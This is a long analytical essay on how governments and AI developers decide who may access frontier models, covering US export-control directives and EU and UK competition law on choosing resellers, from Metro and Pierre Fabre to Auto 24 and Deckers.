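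The administration has since agreed on more commitments with developers, though apparently none on this point. On 3 December 2026, officials met companies that had signed its AI accord, including SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. These milestones concern model safety and the companies' internal controls.

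### The security case for government selection

The reasoning behind Project Glasswing also applies to a government list. Banks and power companies that get a model a month before attackers do can use that time to repair their systems. The order of access therefore matters a great deal, and a developer has commercial reasons to put its best customers first.

A government's intelligence agencies may also know things that a developer doesn't, such as that a seemingly respectable company is a front or that a foreign service is already inside a water utility's network. They often can't share this information with a private firm, let alone with the applicant. Developers also disagree about whom to refuse, as the Singapore sales showed, and a company that one developer turns away can go to another. A government can apply one decision to all developers.

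Secrecy can also help, because if the government published a 50% ownership limit, a buyer could restructure to 49%. Even critics accept much of this case. De Mooy considers security review before release reasonable in principle, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in statute.

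These arguments justify a head start for defenders and the exclusion of hostile states. They are a much weaker reason to cut off every foreign user of a model already on general sale. Legion, a legal technology company, has employees in Canada who lost access to Fable 5 in June, although nobody suggested that they worked for Chinese intelligence.

Officials could publish the types of organisation that qualify as trusted partners and still keep the intelligence about a particular applicant secret. De Mooy notes that the United States has long done something similar with encryption and computing hardware, publishing the export thresholds while keeping its assessment methods classified. This let companies tell whether they needed a licence without showing adversaries how the government tested the products.

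### Did Commerce have the legal power?

The June directive depended on treating access to a model as an export. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. This applies only if the technology is "released". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who sends a prompt and gets an answer never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The Commerce Department stated in 2016 that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release.

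Commerce's best answer may be that distillation makes access a way of transferring some of the technology. Harvard Law Review replies that engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules on releases to foreign nationals exclude that version. The analogy is persuasive but imperfect. Distillation does not recover the original, which helps Anthropic's side, but developers' own accounts suggest that it can work at a scale that reverse engineering rarely reaches.

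Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that Commerce told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Industry has relied on those opinions ever since. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access. This suggests that Commerce does not already have that power, although legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

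Lutnick's two legal grounds also fitted the directive poorly. One concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, while the directive covered foreigners everywhere. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technologies. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked whether Commerce had carried out the consultation and given the public notice that they said the law requires. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control office, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not conducted a review and that the law did not require one.

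Legion sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. If so, Commerce could use the same legal theory against another developer before any judge has ruled on it.

The Center for American Progress calls the directive a stark contradiction of Executive Order 14409, in which Trump disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. The contradiction is more political than legal, because the disclaimer covers only the order's section on frontier models and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. The order also expressly gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a rejected partner cannot rely on it.

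The legal objections have less force against the voluntary framework, because the government needs a statute to compel a company but not to ask for its cooperation. Whether developers can really refuse is therefore legally important. A developer challenging its treatment would have to show that the request was in effect an order, and the government could still send it another letter.

### What companies could not plan for

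National Law Review noted that nothing about the June episode appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. There was a precedent in April 2025, when Commerce used a private letter to restrict Nvidia's sales of its H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, and the only public record was the company's securities filing. An intermediary has even less warning than the developer, because the letter goes to somebody else. A reseller could have met every condition in its contract and still lost the product in one evening.

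The executive order's 30-day review offers developers more certainty, but De Mooy says that the GPT-5.6 launch left basic points unsettled. Outsiders don't know when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension or what happens when they run out. De Mooy proposes that the model should go on sale by default unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. Officials could still stop a dangerous release, but they would have to justify any delay.

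An unexplained list also invites suspicion of favouritism, because a company on poor terms with the administration can't tell whether it was refused over its security or its politics. The Center for American Progress imagined officials giving early access to the Republican Party but not to the Democrats before an election. There is no evidence that this happened, but the government's history with Anthropic makes such fears harder to dismiss. In February 2026, after a dispute over military use of the company's technology, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it. A court blocked parts of the action in March.

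The directive also changed what developers collect. Mondaq's article reports that Anthropic updated its privacy policy so that it may record users' citizenship and nationality. With that information, it could obey a similar order without disabling a model for everyone. Users would lose some privacy, and an intermediary could have to ask its own customers for the same details.

### What allies lost

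Foreign governments learned in June that Washington could cut off their companies overnight. French President Emmanuel Macron warned at the G7 summit that such cutoffs would damage American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* similarly argues that allies that can't rely on American models have a reason to build their own, and that poorer countries have a reason to adopt Chinese models that anyone can download and nobody can switch off. National Law Review put Chinese models' share of the text processed on the model router OpenRouter at about 61% in mid-2026. That figure covers one service and is weak evidence about large companies, but it shows that many customers are already willing to use an alternative.

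Britain had a more specific grievance, which was that the Trump administration had asked developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release. The administration reversed the request in October, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). This restored the institute's access but also confirmed that it depends on the US government's consent.

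Excluding allies also creates security risks. A flaw in widely used software exposes a German bank as much as an American one, and an attack on the German bank can spread. The best defence of the American approach is that the restrictions were temporary and that a larger group is harder to keep secure. Those reasons may justify admitting allies a few weeks later, but they are poor reasons for giving them no way to apply.

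### What European law requires

RUSI contrasts the American order with the EU's AI Act, a published statute that sets out the government's powers. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents about a general-purpose model under Article 91. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93 it can request that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, and it can fine a developer that does not comply. It must give its reasons and normally hear the developer first, whereas Anthropic had no hearing before the June directive.

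The Act also gives rights to some intermediaries. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation to firms that intend to build a model into their own AI systems. The documentation must explain the model's abilities and limits, its acceptable uses and the technical means of integrating it. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply, and signatories promise to answer an integrator's request for further information, normally within 14 days.

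These duties mainly help integrators. A reseller that passes a model on unchanged isn't building it into anything, so it probably has no right to the documents. The duties also don't entitle an integrator to the model itself, so a developer could send a European software company a complete description of its model and still refuse to sell the company access.

For the most capable models, the code's list of possible safety measures includes limiting access to vetted users and widening it gradually. A developer can cite this to defend its vetting, but the code does not specify which users to admit, how to check them or whether a refused applicant can appeal. RUSI found the code similarly vague on outside testing, because it does not define the "appropriate access" that evaluators should get.

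A developer's duties to integrators under the Act also begin only when it puts a model on the EU market, so they would not have helped the European banks that wanted Mythos while Anthropic was withholding it from them. The Commission can restrict a model that is too dangerous, but the Act does not let it order a developer to give access to a particular reseller, integrator or cloud platform. A European firm that a developer turns away has to rely on competition law.

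## When must selection criteria be objective and uniform under European competition law?

A supplier with a modest market share can choose its distributors more or less as it likes, because a block exemption protects its contracts. Rejecting a reseller on vague or unevenly applied criteria is therefore not always a breach of EU competition law. The criteria must be objective and uniform when a supplier cannot use the exemption and wants to keep its distribution system outside Article 101(1), the basic ban on agreements that restrict competition. Anthropic may be in that position with all its resellers, and any developer may be in it when dealing with Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

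### A test that began with television sets

Under the European Court of Justice's *Metro v Commission* (1977), selective distribution is compatible with Article 101(1), then numbered 85(1), if the supplier chooses resellers on objective, qualitative criteria concerning the technical qualifications of the reseller and its staff and the suitability of its premises. The supplier must set the same criteria for all potential resellers and apply them without discrimination. The case arose after SABA, a German electronics manufacturer, refused to appoint Metro, which ran self-service warehouses and sold at low margins, as a wholesaler. Metro complained to the European Commission, which approved most of SABA's distribution system in 1975. Metro then challenged the approval in court and lost. The judges conceded that such systems tend to weaken price competition, but considered that firms also compete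 in other ways.

Not all of SABA's conditions were qualitative. It could require a general wholesaler to open a specialised electronics department, but requiring that department to match a specialist's turnover went beyond a qualitative condition, as did the six-month supply contracts and the obligations to hold stock. These terms indirectly limited the number of outlets, because a firm might meet every qualitative condition and still be unable or unwilling to promise the sales. SABA could keep them only because the Commission had exempted them for their benefits, such as steadier supplies.

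By the same reasoning, a developer that admitted resellers only if they met a sales target, like the customer numbers in Anthropic's partner tiers, would be requiring more than fitness to resell its models.

*L'Oreal v AMCK* (1980), a European Court of Justice case about Kérastase hair products, made the test stricter by requiring courts to ask whether the product's characteristics call for selective distribution at all, and whether national rules on who may sell it already meet that need. Under later judgments, a system falls outside Article 101(1) if the product needs it to preserve quality and ensure proper use, the criteria are objective and qualitative, the supplier sets them uniformly and applies them without discrimination, and they go no further than necessary. *Selective distribution*, a guide by the law firm Ashurst, adds that the system should improve competition on something other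 than price, such as service.

A criterion that looks qualitative can still limit the number of resellers. In a cosmetics case summarised by Lexploria, a legal database, a rule that only dispensing chemists could sell the products counted as quantitative. A developer that accepted only resellers on the US government's list of trusted partners would risk the same classification, because a firm cannot join that list just by becoming more competent.

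A supplier must also apply its criteria uniformly. The Commission accused the manufacturer AEG of departing from its own conditions, according to an Advocate General's opinion on the legal site lagen.nu. Hoffmann (2014), in *Restrictions on Selective Distribution Systems on the Internet*, described a maker of school bags that barred its retailers from selling on eBay to protect the brand's image while selling the same bags through a discount chain. A Berlin court held in 2013 that a supplier might justify such a ban but had to apply it without discrimination. An AI developer would have a similar problem if it required an outside security audit from a small reseller but waived it for a large one that carried the same risk.

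### Which reasons the courts accept

Pierre Fabre, a French cosmetics company, required a qualified pharmacist to be physically present at every sale, which ruled out selling online. It argued that customers needed personal advice on products for delicate skin. In *Pierre Fabre Dermo Cosmétique* (2011), the European Court of Justice noted that it had already rejected arguments about advice and incorrect use as grounds for banning online sales of non-prescription medicines and contact lenses. The court also refused to accept the products' prestigious image as a reason.

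Under the judgment, a selective system without an objective justification counts as a restriction "by object", meaning that its content is harmful enough that an authority need not prove its effects. A developer that can't explain why its model needs vetted resellers is therefore in a worse position than a supplier with an ordinary distribution contract.

Coty, which sells luxury cosmetics, let its authorised retailers sell online but not through other companies' visible platforms, such as Amazon's German site. In *Coty v Parfumerie Akzente* (2017), the European Court of Justice accepted that luxury goods may need selective distribution to preserve their image, and found that Coty's ban appeared proportionate. Letting retailers use platforms on certain conditions would have been less effective, because Coty had no contract with the platforms and could not make them meet its standards. The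 ban also left open the most important online channel, retailers' own online shops, which more than 90% of the distributors in a Commission survey had.

A developer could borrow this reasoning to forbid resale through unapproved sellers. If an authorised reseller supplies a second firm, which supplies a third, the developer has no contract with the firm that knows the customer. The argument is weaker for a reseller like Carahsoft, whose customers accept the developer's terms directly.

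### Does a frontier model need selected resellers?

Unlike these products, a frontier model can help its buyer attack somebody else. Preventing attacks is a more serious reason for choosing resellers than protecting a perfume's image, and it fits the words "proper use" reasonably well. The EU's code of practice also lists vetted access as a possible safety measure.

A developer can distinguish its case from that of Pierre Fabre, which a rejected reseller would cite because the company also relied on proper use and lost. The developer wants to protect third parties from deliberate misuse and can leave online sales open, whereas Pierre Fabre wanted to protect buyers from their own mistakes and shut off online sales entirely.

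Strict criteria for resellers are harder to justify when the developer checks its own customers less. If anyone can open a direct account with an email address and a payment card, a reseller can ask why its customers need closer inspection. The developer can answer that it sees a direct customer's prompts and can close the account, but may be unable to do either when the customer buys through a reseller or platform. That answer supports checks that give the developer the information it would have about a direct customer, but not a demand that resellers investigate their customers' shareholders when the developer never does this for its direct customers.

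The need to restrict resale also varies by model. A restriction is much easier to defend for a model that can find and exploit software flaws than for a small, cheap one that drafts emails. A developer that uses one approval process for all its models, as Anthropic appears to do for resellers on Bedrock, would have to justify that process for the weakest model too.

Under the *L'Oreal* judgment, a supplier can't justify its own system if national rules already achieve the aim, so it helps a developer that no EU rule requires cloud resellers to identify owners. But according to Hoffmann, Pierre Fabre's requirement failed partly because it went beyond French legislation. A developer should therefore be able to point to a danger that existing law doesn't cover, such as the distillation campaigns, and not just to its preference for stricter rules.

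### The block exemption

Many suppliers do not need objective and uniform selection criteria, because the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2022/720* (2022) exempts agreements between firms at different levels of a supply chain if the supplier has no more than 30% of the market on which it sells and the buyer has no more than 30% of the market on which it buys. The regulation runs until 31 May 2034.

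Below those ceilings, a supplier can cap the number of its distributors. It must use "specified criteria", but in *Auto 24*, a case about Land Rover dealers, the Court held that quantitative criteria need not be uniform or objectively justified, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Clear roads ahead*. That case concerned a separate regulation for cars, but its reasoning probably applies here too. If OpenAI stays below 30%, it could limit itself to 20 European resellers.

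Some terms remove a contract's exemption at any market share. A supplier may not fix a reseller's prices or set a minimum price. In a selective distribution system, it also may not stop retailers from selling to end users, whichever side makes the first approach, or stop authorised distributors from supplying one another. For example, Anthropic could not forbid an authorised reseller in Poland to answer an enquiry from Italy.

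The regulation also lets a developer forbid sales to unauthorised resellers, decide where an authorised reseller sets up business and keep wholesalers from selling to end users. Anthropic, for example, could limit a distributor like Westcon-Comstor to supplying resellers.

The ownership rule fits badly with this list. Anthropic's resellers must refuse a Russian group's Polish subsidiary, but that subsidiary is an end user, and the regulation has no exception for end users whose owners the supplier distrusts. Coty's ban on sales through third-party platforms fell outside this provision's predecessor partly because the platforms' customers could not be distinguished from other online shoppers. Companies with Russian or Chinese majority owners can be distinguished from other customers, so on a plain reading the reseller's contract could lose its exemption because of the rule.

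Anthropic would reply that its object is to prevent misuse and state access, not to divide up customers. This argument would be strong where sanctions law already forbids the sale, because the reseller would have to refuse anyway. But much of the policy goes further than sanctions law, and no court has decided whether a security purpose takes such a rule outside the provision.

### Who is above 30%?

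*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites an estimate of what businesses spent in 2025 on access to models through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. Anthropic received 40% of this spending, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%. The regulation uses the previous calendar year's sales, so the 2025 figures would apply in 2026. By this estimate, Anthropic's share would exceed the ceiling for its reseller contracts, while OpenAI's and Google's would not.

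The estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, so it is a poor basis for a legal conclusion. An authority would collect the companies' own sales figures. It would also have to define the market, and nobody has settled that definition for AI models. In *Metro*, SABA's share was between 5% and 10% whether the market was colour televisions or all home electronics, but Anthropic's share could change with the definition.

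If the market also included spending equal to a third of Menlo's total, and none of it went to Anthropic, Anthropic's share would fall to exactly 30%, which still qualifies. Some of that extra spending might come from businesses that run downloaded models on their own machines. Leaving out Meta, whose models customers can download, would instead raise Anthropic's share to about 43% and OpenAI's to about 29%. A separate market for models that write code would probably raise Anthropic's share further, because Ramzanali and Rajan attribute part of the recent shift in shares to coding tools. The market could also be European rather than global, but Menlo's figures, as Ramzanali and Rajan give them, have no European breakdown.

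If a supplier's market share starts at or below 30% and later rises above it, the exemption continues for two calendar years after the year in which the share first exceeded 30%. If this happened to Anthropic in 2025, its older contracts would stay exempt until the end of 2027. The exemption might not cover contracts with resellers authorised in February 2026, because Anthropic's share was arguably already too high when they signed.

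A contract can still be lawful above the ceiling, but it is no longer presumed to do more good than harm, so the supplier has to pass the *Metro* test or justify its restrictions individually. The Commission can also stop the exemption from applying to particular restraints where parallel networks of similar agreements cover more than half a market. Menlo estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together have 67%, so this could matter if both adopted similar resale restrictions. The judges in *Metro* had the same concern and said the outcome might differ if systems like SABA's multiplied until they drove out self-service wholesalers.

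### When the distributor makes a rival model

The regulation normally excludes agreements between competitors, but it makes an exception for suppliers that sell both directly and through independent resellers, as Anthropic does. The reseller may compete with Anthropic for customers but not at the level where it buys, so it cannot supply models of its own. CloudKeeper would qualify for this exception.

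Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer their own models. If those models compete with Claude, an agreement to sell Claude through one of their clouds falls outside the exemption, whatever the parties' market shares. Google is the clearest case, since its Gemini models are among Claude's main competitors. Amazon and Microsoft might argue that their own models are too weak to be in the same market as Claude. But the regulation also treats a firm as a competitor if it would realistically enter the market within a short period. Amazon has the money, chips and customers to do so, but it is less certain whether it could train a comparable model quickly.

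Arguing for a broad market would help Anthropic bring its market share below 30%, but would make Amazon and Microsoft more clearly its competitors. Arguing for a narrow market of the strongest models would have the opposite effects.

Calling the platform an online intermediary, which brings a developer and a customer together, would not restore the exemption, because the regulation also excludes intermediaries that compete in selling the services they host. The exemption may also not apply if the platform keeps a copy of the model, because the regulation covers intellectual property only when it is secondary to a purchase or resale. A court might therefore see AWS's contract for Claude mainly as a licence.

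A platform might instead be the developer's agent. A genuine agent sells on a principal's behalf and bears little or no commercial risk of its own, so competition law largely treats the principal's instructions about those sales as the principal's own business decisions. *The European Commission adopts the new Vertical Block Exemption Regulation (VBER)* (Van Bael & Bellis, 2022) noted that firms acting for several principals may find it harder to qualify as agents. AWS is unlikely to qualify because it sells many developers' models and invests in the machines that run them. Microsoft is a closer case with Claude, because Anthropic runs the service and Microsoft mainly handles billing, but Microsoft also offers models from many suppliers.

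A cloud platform agreement without the exemption can still be lawful, but each restriction needs its own justification. Sharing information needs particular care because the customer usage figures that Anthropic received from Google, a rival, could reveal abuse but could also help a sales team.

The same concern limits what a developer may ask of ordinary resellers. When the two compete for customers, the exemption covers only information that directly relates to carrying out the agreement and is necessary to improve production or distribution. The Commission's examples include details of promotional campaigns and new products (Gómez-Acebo & Pombo, 2022). A buyer's identity and owners probably qualify if the developer uses them to enforce a lawful condition, but the prices the reseller charges each buyer probably do not. A developer could reduce the risk by having a security team with no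 role in sales receive the customer data.

### Integrators are customers more than distributors

The Metro test suits resellers, although it developed around shops and goods. Its requirement for suitable premises would have to become one for suitable systems, and staff would need to recognise suspicious customers instead of explaining products. The regulation covers services as well as goods, so this adaptation is modest.

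Unlike a reseller, an integrator that builds Claude into a code-review tool sells the tool, and its customers cannot use Claude however they like. Choosing which integrators to supply is therefore closer to choosing customers than to choosing distributors, and *Metro* does not require a supplier to treat all potential customers uniformly. Contract restrictions must still comply with Article 101, and a dominant developer has extra duties when it refuses supply. A chat app that lets users send any question to a choice of models is closer to a reseller, so its owner would have a better claim to uniform criteria than the maker of a parcel-tracking assistant.

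An exception in the regulation lets a supplier stop its distributors from selling components to customers who would use them to make the same type of goods as the supplier's. A ban on supplying anyone who would train a rival model has a similar purpose, so developers that fear distillation could try to rely on the exception, but a court would have to stretch its wording. It concerns parts that a manufacturer builds into its goods, and a distiller learns from a model's answers without incorporating the model itself.

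### Five criteria against the Metro conditions

The table applies the test to a reseller of a frontier model in the EU. The results are predictions, since no court has applied *Metro* to AI models.

| Criterion | Does the product need it? | Objective and qualitative? | Uniform and non-discriminatory? | No further than necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security certification | Yes if the reseller handles prompts or access keys | Yes, if any competent firm can earn it | Yes, without waivers for favoured partners | Only if equivalent evidence counts |
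| Customer checks | Yes, where the developer can't see the buyer | Yes, if the required evidence is clear | Doubtful if direct customers face much lighter checks | Identity and purpose, yes; monitoring all use, doubtful |
| Ownership | Arguable for the most capable models | Majority stakes, yes; control, less clearly | Yes, if it covers every owner posing the same risk | Doubtful for weak models |
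| Region | Rarely within the EU | Yes | Yes, if the same reasons decide each country | Hard to defend within the EU |
| Not competing | No | Objective, but not about fitness | Doubtful if large competitors are exempt | No |

Security certification is the nearest equivalent to SABA's requirements for trained staff and suitable premises, but it is most open to challenge on proportionality. A reseller that handles only orders and invoices should not need the same certificate as one that routes every prompt through its own servers. A small firm should also be able to offer an independent test if a certificate would cost more than the firm's likely profit on the product.

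In *Metro*, SABA required its wholesalers to make sure that the shops they supplied were authorised, and to record serial numbers, dates of sale and buyers' names. The Court held that a supplier entitled to select its resellers must also be able to check that they sell only to authorised ones. Such checks fall outside Article 101(1) as long as they go no further than that purpose requires and the condition they enforce is qualitative. If a developer's rule on owners is unlawful, the duty to investigate owners is therefore unlawful too.

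The judgment also suggests how far a reseller must investigate. Businesses buying SABA equipment for their own use had to sign a declaration of its commercial purpose. The Court found this reasonable, partly because wholesalers did not have to check personally that buyers complied. Asking a customer what it will use a model for is very similar, but requiring the reseller to read the customer's prompts afterwards goes well beyond it. To justify this, a developer would need to show that misuse of its model is harder to undo than private use of a television bought for an office. That should not be difficult for a model with strong hacking abilities.

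An ownership rule is the hardest criterion to judge. A developer can state it precisely and apply it to everyone, but it has nothing to do with how well a reseller does its job. Anthropic's concern about Chinese intelligence law relates to what might happen to the service. However, its stated aim of keeping Chinese-owned companies from using Claude to compete with American ones would give a court evidence of a competitive motive.

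Proportionality depends on what the reseller can access, so refusing a Chinese-owned firm as a distributor of the most capable models is easier to defend than refusing it the whole range. The developer could cite *Coty* for the view that a ban may work better than conditions it cannot verify, especially when a parent company can give secret orders. The reseller would answer that, unlike Amazon in Coty's case, it has a contract with the developer and would accept inspections.

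A developer may decide where its authorised resellers set up business. Excluding resellers outside the EU will often have little effect on trade within it, but excluding those in particular member states is harder to justify, because creating a single market is one of the main purposes of the competition rules. A developer that thought one member state too risky would need evidence about that country that remained valid despite open borders and online sales.

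A ban on selling competing models most clearly fails the *Metro* test for selection criteria. In *Metro*, the Court said that a wholesaler's job is to supply shops with goods from competing manufacturers, not to promote one of them. The block exemption can still cover a general promise not to sell competing products for up to five years, but not a promise to avoid particular competitors' brands. Below the 30% market-share threshold, OpenAI could ask a reseller to sell only OpenAI's models for three years, but could not rely on the exemption if it told the reseller to drop only Anthropic's. A ban on using a model's answers to train a competing model needs a separate assessment because it restricts what customers do, not who may sell.

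### A failed test does not force the developer to sell

A system that fails the Metro test is not automatically unlawful. Under *L'Oreal*, a court must still consider whether the agreement affects trade between member states and whether it has the object or effect of restricting competition. To do this, the court compares the market with what it would be like without the agreement, and considers the parties' importance and any similar agreements. Under *Pierre Fabre*, a selective system with no objective justification restricts competition by object, which makes the rejected reseller's case easier.

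The developer can then try to justify the restriction under Article 101(3). It must show that the agreement improves production, distribution or technical progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that each restriction is indispensable, and that substantial competition remains. Security benefits are hard to fit under the consumer condition because they may go to people who never bought the model, such as a hospital protected from an attack when the developer refuses a careless reseller. The developer would do better to argue that its own customers get a safer and more reliable service, and that without vetting it would have released the model to fewer of them.

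If that also fails, the restrictive terms are void, but this doesn't give the reseller a contract. In *Auto 24* the Court also held that a supplier's failure to meet a condition of a block exemption does not in itself entitle an applicant to damages or oblige the supplier to admit it, according to Agence Europe's *Extent of selection criteria for car distributors*. An applicant would have to prove a breach of Article 101 to claim compensation.

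A French case went further in the supplier's favour. A garage in the Angers region had sold Mercedes-Benz cars since 1970. Mercedes-Benz ended that arrangement in 2003 but kept the garage as an authorised repairer until 2016. The garage then applied to remain one and met the qualitative criteria. Mercedes-Benz refused to examine the application, saying that earlier lawsuits had destroyed its confidence in the garage, and appointed another company.

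On 16 February 2022 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, rejected the garage's challenge. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Cour De Cassation Validates The Refusal By The Head Of A Selective* (2022) explains, the judges held that meeting the criteria gives an applicant no right to approval. Competition law prohibits applying the criteria in a discriminatory way, and a refusal breaches Article 101 only if its object or effect is to distort competition, so harm to one applicant is not enough.

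Ashurst takes nearly the opposite view, that refusing a distributor who meets the qualitative criteria would probably be an unlawful restriction. Its guide describes the law under the previous block exemption, but the disagreement is about *Metro*, which has not changed. The two positions are partly compatible. A supplier that turns away qualified applicants is no longer selecting purely on its stated criteria, so it may lose the protection of *Metro*. But the applicant still has to show harm to competition, and even then may not get a contract.

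The ruling would help a developer that refuses a qualified reseller after a dispute, at least in France. Anthropic could cite it to defend the "sole discretion" in its partner agreement, although the case concerned repair shops and the agreement gives no right to resell. The ruling would help much less if Anthropic refused one reseller over an old lawsuit and admitted another with the same history.

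### Britain after *Deckers*

Britain has its own ban on restrictive agreements, in Chapter I of the Competition Act 1998, and its own block exemption. The UK Government (2022) introduced the exemption to replace the EU regulation that Britain had kept after leaving the Union. The British exemption closely mirrors the EU's, according to JD Supra's *EU Commission Adopts New Vertical Rules*. It has since become harder to persuade the courts that a flawed system is unlawful.

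Deckers, which supplies HOKA running shoes, required its retailers to get consent for any website and to use a domain name similar to their shop's name. Lewis Silkin's *Court of Appeal overturns CAT ruling in selective distribution case* (2026) recounts that Up & Running, a specialist retailer, wanted to clear stock through an anonymous discount site. Deckers ended its agreement with the retailer. In October 2024 the Competition Appeal Tribunal found that the restrictions were an indirect attempt to fix prices and that the block exemption did not apply. Willkie (2024) reported that the tribunal nonetheless declined to order Deckers to supply the shoes and left damages to a separate trial.

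On 8 May 2026 the Court of Appeal overturned the tribunal's finding that Deckers' system restricted competition by object. The system did not meet the Metro conditions, as Pinsent Masons explains, but the court held that this did not settle the question. The tribunal had treated the purpose of the restrictions as decisive and should also have weighed their content and their legal and economic context. Britain's competition authority intervened to support Deckers on this point, according to the Court of Appeal's *Deckers UK Limited v Up & Running (UK) Limited*. Mishcon de Reya's *Deckers v Up and Running* notes that even "hardcore" pricing restrictions, which remove a contract's block exemption, are not automatically restrictions by object.

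EU judges also look at context, and *Pierre Fabre* required an individual examination of the clause, so the two systems are closer than their results suggest. But *Pierre Fabre* starts from the position that selective distribution without an objective justification is a restriction by object, while a British court must now look at the economic reality before reaching that conclusion. A British reseller that Anthropic rejected could therefore prove that the criteria were vague and unevenly applied and still lose, unless it also showed that the refusal harmed competition in selling AI models or was likely to.

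## Must the criteria be published?

A rejected reseller that has never seen a developer's criteria can hardly show that they were vague or unevenly applied. EU competition law still lets a supplier keep its criteria private, as long as someone can check them. The leading case concerns a Land Rover dealer in south-western France.

### A dealer in Périgueux

Auto 24 had been the exclusive Land Rover dealer in Périgueux since 1994. Jaguar Land Rover's French importer ended the contract with two years' notice. When the notice ran out in September 2004, the importer kept Auto 24 as an authorised repairer but refused to let it continue selling new cars. A commercial court in Versailles found that the importer had discriminated in handling Auto 24's application and ordered it to pay €100,000 for lost profit.

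The importer refused again in January 2006, this time relying on a table dated 8 April 2005 that provided for 72 dealership agreements covering 109 sites in France. Périgueux was not on the list. Nine months later another authorised dealer opened a second outlet in nearby Trélissac. Auto 24 sued for compensation, arguing that the importer had to justify its limit economically and apply it uniformly to every applicant. Auto 24 lost in Bordeaux and Paris and appealed to the Cour de cassation, which asked the European Court of Justice what "specified criteria" meant in the EU's block exemption for car distribution.

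In *Auto 24 v Jaguar Land Rover France SAS* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the criteria are those "whose precise content may be verified". The supplier does not have to publish them, because publication could compromise business secrets or even make collusion easier. The Cour de cassation ruled against Auto 24 in January 2013. It held that the table was a criterion whose content could be checked, and that no French or EU rule required the importer to justify the limit (Groves, 2013, *Auto 24 case*).

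The two lawsuits raised different questions, but they suggest how useful a dated document is to a supplier. The table also made the outlet in Trélissac look less suspicious. Under the car exemption, a supplier could not stop its authorised dealers from opening more outlets, so the new outlet did not prove that the importer had secretly made room for a dealer it favoured.

### How far the ruling reaches

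The regulation that the Court interpreted has expired. In a 2012 note on Mondaq, the law firm CMS argued that the ruling applied to selective distribution in every industry, because the general block exemption also uses the words "specified criteria". The European Commission (2022) took the same position in its guidelines on agreements between suppliers and distributors, where it cited *Auto 24* by analogy for the rule that a supplier need not publish its selection criteria. The guidelines do not bind national courts, but a court would need a good reason to read the same words differently.

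The Commission's statement concerns agreements within the block exemption's 30% ceilings, which Anthropic may exceed. If it does, its reseller contracts would have to pass the *Metro* test or qualify for an individual exemption. The judges in *Auto 24* considered *Metro* irrelevant to the question before them, and no judgment discussed here settles whether a supplier above the ceiling must publish its criteria.

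A supplier probably does not have to publish its criteria. The judges applied their definition of "specified criteria" to both qualitative and quantitative systems, and the old car regulation exempted qualitative systems at any market share, so they accepted unpublished criteria even for a supplier with a very large share. The *Metro* test requires a supplier to set its criteria uniformly for all potential resellers, which it can do in a document that it shows only to applicants. A rejected reseller could argue that secret criteria favour firms that already know the supplier, because firms that never see the criteria cannot prepare to meet them. That is a reasonable argument about discrimination, but it would require evidence that some applicants received better information than others.

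An authority can still review unpublished criteria. The European Commission notes that a supplier can lose the exemption if its system appreciably restricts competition without enough benefit to compensate, for example because the criteria are unrelated to the product's characteristics. A developer that required every reseller to have €50 million in turnover would struggle to justify the threshold, since turnover has little to do with whether a firm can recognise a front company.

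The Court's two reasons for allowing secrecy apply to some criteria much better than others. If OpenAI announced that it would appoint 20 European resellers, its competitors would learn how widely it meant to sell and might hold back their own expansion, so keeping the number private makes sense. Publishing a requirement that resellers identify their customers' owners would reveal almost nothing a competitor could use, and hundreds of resellers would know about it anyway.

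### What verification requires in practice

The Court did not explain who should verify the criteria or how. The importer's table of towns met the standard because any reader could see that Périgueux was missing. A developer with more complicated criteria has to do more to make them verifiable.

A developer needs a written version of its criteria that predates the refusal. Without one, a court cannot tell whether the developer applied an existing rule or invented an explanation after the reseller complained. The developer should also keep every earlier version, because the relevant one is whichever applied on the day of the refusal. If it wants to keep the text secret, it can publish a digital fingerprint of the document, a short code that would change if anyone altered a word. The code does not reveal the text, but a judge can later use it to confirm that the document is the original.

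The wording must also be exact enough for a stranger to apply, such as "an independent audit in the past 12 months" rather than "adequate security." Anthropic's ownership rule has a public 50% threshold, but its result for a chain of majority stakes depends on how Anthropic counts them. If Anthropic has never written down its method, a court could not verify this part of the rule.

Someone outside the developer must then be able to read the criteria. In EU competition law, a firm that relies on an exemption must prove that it qualifies, so in a lawsuit the developer would have to produce its criteria. National courts hearing competition damages claims can order disclosure while protecting confidential material. But a reseller should not have to sue to find out which certificate it lacked. Sending the criteria to each applicant, under a confidentiality agreement where necessary, is much cheaper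 for both sides.

*Auto 24* does not oblige a supplier to give reasons for a refusal. A developer should at least record its reasons when it decides, because a judge who has read the criteria still needs to know which one the applicant failed. If the developer also tells the applicant, an honest firm can correct a mistake.

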